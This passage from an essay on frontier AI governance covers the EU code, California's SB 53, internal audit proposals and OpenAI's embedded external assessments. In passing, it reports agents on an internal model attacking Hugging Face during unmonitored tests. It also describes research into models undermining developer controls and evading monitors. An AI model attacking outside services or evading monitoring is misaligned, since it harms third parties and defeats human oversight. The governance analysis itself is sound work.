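The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer than any company policy to requiring separate jobs. Developers join it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale.

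| Responsibility | Who would normally hold it under the code |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or a similar person, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

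A company that follows this pattern can presume it has met this part of the code, and other companies may use a different arrangement if they can justify it. The third row is the most relevant to OpenAI. A vice president of research and safety does not seem to fit it, because the role includes research duties. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

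OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its European and Californian duties. The document does not specify who holds that role. Its section on responsibility makes OpenAI Ireland Limited answerable for the code and that company's board responsible for oversight, but does not name executives for the other three jobs. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework, which may name them.

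The Irish board has legal responsibility for oversight. Whether it can exercise that oversight in practice depends on what its directors learn about experiments in San Francisco and whether they could stop one. If a European regulator asked who had known about the June warning, a useful answer would include a specific person's name and telephone number.

### What California's law enforces

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, its strictest requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance, but the law does not require a separate safety team or specify who may approve a release.

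The law does more for individual employees. Large developers must give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report a danger, and must update the person who reported it each month on the company's response. They must also share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter, and may not retaliate against these staff. In principle, an engineer who disagreed with the advice of 27 June could now reach the board without going through the research department. Sharing reports quarterly would be too slow for an attack that took a weekend, though the company can act on a report sooner.

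The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a careful lawyer may advise the company to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has done this by writing a second, weaker document, the Governance Framework. The original Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it provides for outside tests. Under the Governance Framework, the company writes a justification "informed by" the group's recommendations, and it "may" consult outsiders. The newer document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released.

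OpenAI (2026) answers that the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach and that the Governance Framework addresses particular laws. That is a reasonable way to organise documents, but the critics are right that a promise the state can enforce is worth more than one the company can drop. Most of the Safety Advisory Group's authority seems to rest on promises that OpenAI can drop.

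### Schuett's three lines for AI companies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in 2022 that AI companies adopt the three lines model used by banks. Research and product teams would be the first line, and specialists in risk, law and compliance would be the second. Schuett thought this would help companies find risks that no team was managing and give boards a better view of what executives were doing.

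Schuett's 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, focuses on the third line, internal audit. The auditors would report to the board instead of senior managers. They would check whether the company's safety practices work, correct the board's understanding of the risk, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that an auditor who doesn't understand AI will miss bad practices.

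An auditor of this kind might have helped OpenAI before July by asking for a list of every test involving an advanced model and checking which ones had monitoring. This would have revealed the unmonitored tests even if nobody had predicted an attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring policy would have found nothing wrong.

The EU code has since adopted most of Schuett's scheme. The code's owners resemble the first line, its monitoring executive the second, and its assurance role the third. The companies have been slower to adopt the scheme, at least in public. OpenAI has a board committee and an advisory group, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the company had set up the audit and risk committee it had promised the attorneys general. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review of its procedures about once a year,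 which covers part of an auditor's job. The review was to check whether Anthropic had followed its policy, so passing it would not show that the policy was strong.

### An outside look at Anthropic

Anthropic took a different position from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued existing guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's own staff had therefore produced the evidence it used to argue that it did not need to slow down.

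In November METR published an outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to develop its models faster. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself. Some people in the field are calling for new regulation of the practice.

A company that writes its own risk report could leave out examples that weaken its case, and readers of the public version would then be too confident. Outsiders can correct this only if the company lets them see confidential material.

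An outside reviewer without stop authority has to persuade the company's leaders or the public, so its access and its right to publish matter a great deal.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four would study how OpenAI trains, tests or monitors its models, and some of their staff would work at the company.

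Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether monitors could detect it. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work.

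Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the terms of the pilot unusually clearly, so readers can judge the arrangement by the four parts of independence.

| Part of independence | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Transluce controls its report and sends the full version to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Budget | It accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks |
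| Information | It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides |
| Careers | OpenAI must approve the individual staff, and the two organisations intend to agree on a larger assessment in 2027 |

Transluce is most independent in its reporting line and budget. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or deletions, it can appeal to executives and then to the committee, or go directly to the committee. This gives Kolter and the other directors information that does not pass through OpenAI's managers, which they have apparently lacked. Transluce will also publish which access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

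The arrangement's weakest point is the limit on what Transluce can publish. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential material, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that exist only inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on such a model. If Transluce found the same tendency in another internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

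Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it could also delay bad news until after a launch.

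Critics say these limits fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial conversation, which may deter an employee with an embarrassing story.

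OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce accepts that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible assessors, but sees it as a retreat from the September pledge.

The restriction on conversations may do more harm than the restriction on documents. The Starliner investigation showed that private interviews can reveal what formal meetings do not. At OpenAI, a team could see the message board in May, and responders discussed the suspicious activity in June. An assessor who could talk freely to those people might have heard about it before reading any report. Transluce's pilot was due to begin in early December 2026. The first test will be whether the assessors find a problem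 that OpenAI's safety staff had missed or had failed to get anyone to act on.
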